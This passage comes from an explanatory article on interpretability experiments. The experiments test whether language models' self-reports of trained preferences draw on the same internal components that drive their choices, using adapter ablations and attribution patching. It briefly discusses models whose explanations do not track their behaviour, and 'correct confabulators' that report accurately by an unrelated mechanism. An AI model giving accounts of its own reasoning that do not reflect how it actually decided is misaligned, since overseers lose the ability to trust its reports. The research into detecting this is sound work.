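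Atkinson and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained only *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to each of its 64 layers. To look for where the preferences were, they switched off all the adapters below a certain layer, or all those above it, then moved the dividing line and watched how the choices and reports changed. In the version with accurate reports, the changes came 5 or 6 layers lower than in the earlier version.

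Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences had moved to where the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing information could use them. A mechanism in layer 40, for example, couldn't use a preference that enters at layer 50.

Comparing two versions doesn't show whether the move made the reports accurate or just happened alongside it, so the researchers controlled the location directly in the 40-layer Qwen3-14B. When they trained adapters on every layer, the model couldn't report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports were markedly better. Having fewer adapters doesn't explain the improvement, because faithfulness was about zero or below when they froze the early layers and trained only later ones.

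Results for another model family, Gemma 4, partly agree. The 31-billion-parameter version also held its preferences in earlier layers when its reports were accurate. But its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor, so the delay isn't a general feature of learning a preference.

### Do choosing and reporting use the same parts?

The location of a preference in the model explains how a self-report could draw on it, but a self-report could draw just as easily on a stored belief in an early layer. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether the parts of an adapter that matter for choosing also matter for reporting.

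The researchers froze the checkpoints with poor reports and those with accurate reports, then trained a small new adapter on top of each to make choices for one new character. The two adapters in a pair had the same character, training data and starting values. The researchers kept only the 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well and faithfulness was below 0.3 for the adapter on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the other.

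They then used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to a result without removing the parts one at a time. They ran each adapter at seven strengths between off and fully on. For each number δ that the adapter adds to the model's calculations, they worked out

a = sum over tokens of the average of δ × ∂L/∂δ

where L measures how far the model's predictions are from those it makes with the adapter fully on. The derivative says how much L would change if δ changed slightly, and the average is over the seven strengths. A number has a large score if turning it up does a lot to bring about the adapter's full effect. The researchers calculated one list of scores for choosing between A and B, and another for writing the numbers in a report.

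To compare the two lists, u and v, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and 0 if they have nothing in common:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of 4, 1 and 0 for choosing. If their scores for reporting are 3, 0 and 1, the similarity is 12 / (√17 × √10), or about 0.92. If the reporting scores are instead 0, 1 and 4, the similarity is 1/17, or about 0.06.

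The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. Those models' reports seem to have relied on a layer where training had not put the preference.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked the parts of an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked parts, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task this restored. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to restore a given share of the effect.

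### What a shared mechanism shows

These results are evidence against the simplest kind of bypass, in which the preference is in one place and a belief about it is in another. If choosing and reporting use the same parts of the model, the report depends on something that also produces the choices. Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared cause like this as evidence of grounding.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a preference. Suppose the model stores "Macbeth dislikes noise" in layer 38 and uses it both to choose flats for him and to report his tastes. If that stored item is the preference, the report depends on it. But the model still has to compare the flats and weigh noise against everything else. If a fault in a later layer made it ignore noise when choosing, its choices would change, but it could still report that noise mattered. The report would then depend on the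 stored preference but not on the process that turns it into a choice. People who ask why a model did something are usually asking about that process.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments in which researchers alter a representation and a self-report follows. These experiments show that the report depends on the representation that leads to it, but that representation need not be the state the report describes. The findings of Atkinson and colleagues partly answer this objection, because the parts they identified affect choices as well as reports.

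*Introspective Coupling* found a similar overlap in models that learned to say whether a hint had changed their answer. The researchers copied activations from one question to another at many points in the model. Copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Some overlap was to be expected because the request for an explanation contained the original question. The correlation was 0.53 even in a model whose explanations didn't track its current behaviour. But the trained model's explanations kept up with changes in its behaviour, which a fixed belief would not explain. When its current behaviour disagreed with its training data, its explanations matched the behaviour 79% of the time.

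*Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering a model's emotional states changed how it rated them, as it should if the ratings depend on those states. But asking for a rating disturbed these passing states, so the ratings mostly reflected the states after the question. Preferences stored in the model's weights avoid this problem because a question can't change them, although it may affect how the model applies them.

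In the comparison between adapters, all the accurate reporters used the later checkpoint and all the others used the earlier one, so the difference in similarity could reflect something else that changed between the checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint. Similarity was higher for the characters the model reported on more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

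The method also can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded, because the accurate reporters' scores varied a great deal. If both groups' scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen model from the other group only about 82% of the time. Some accurate reporters with low scores may be what the researchers call correct confabulators, models that give the right answer by a mechanism unrelated to their choices.

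These results come from simple preferences that researchers designed, with a score that adds up five attributes, and instilled through small adapters. The preferences a model acquires in ordinary training may not have this form, and nobody has a list of the true weights to check its reports against. Even in the simple setting, researchers could still run a more direct test by editing the shared parts so that Macbeth likes noise instead of disliking it, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the model's choices and reports reverse together.
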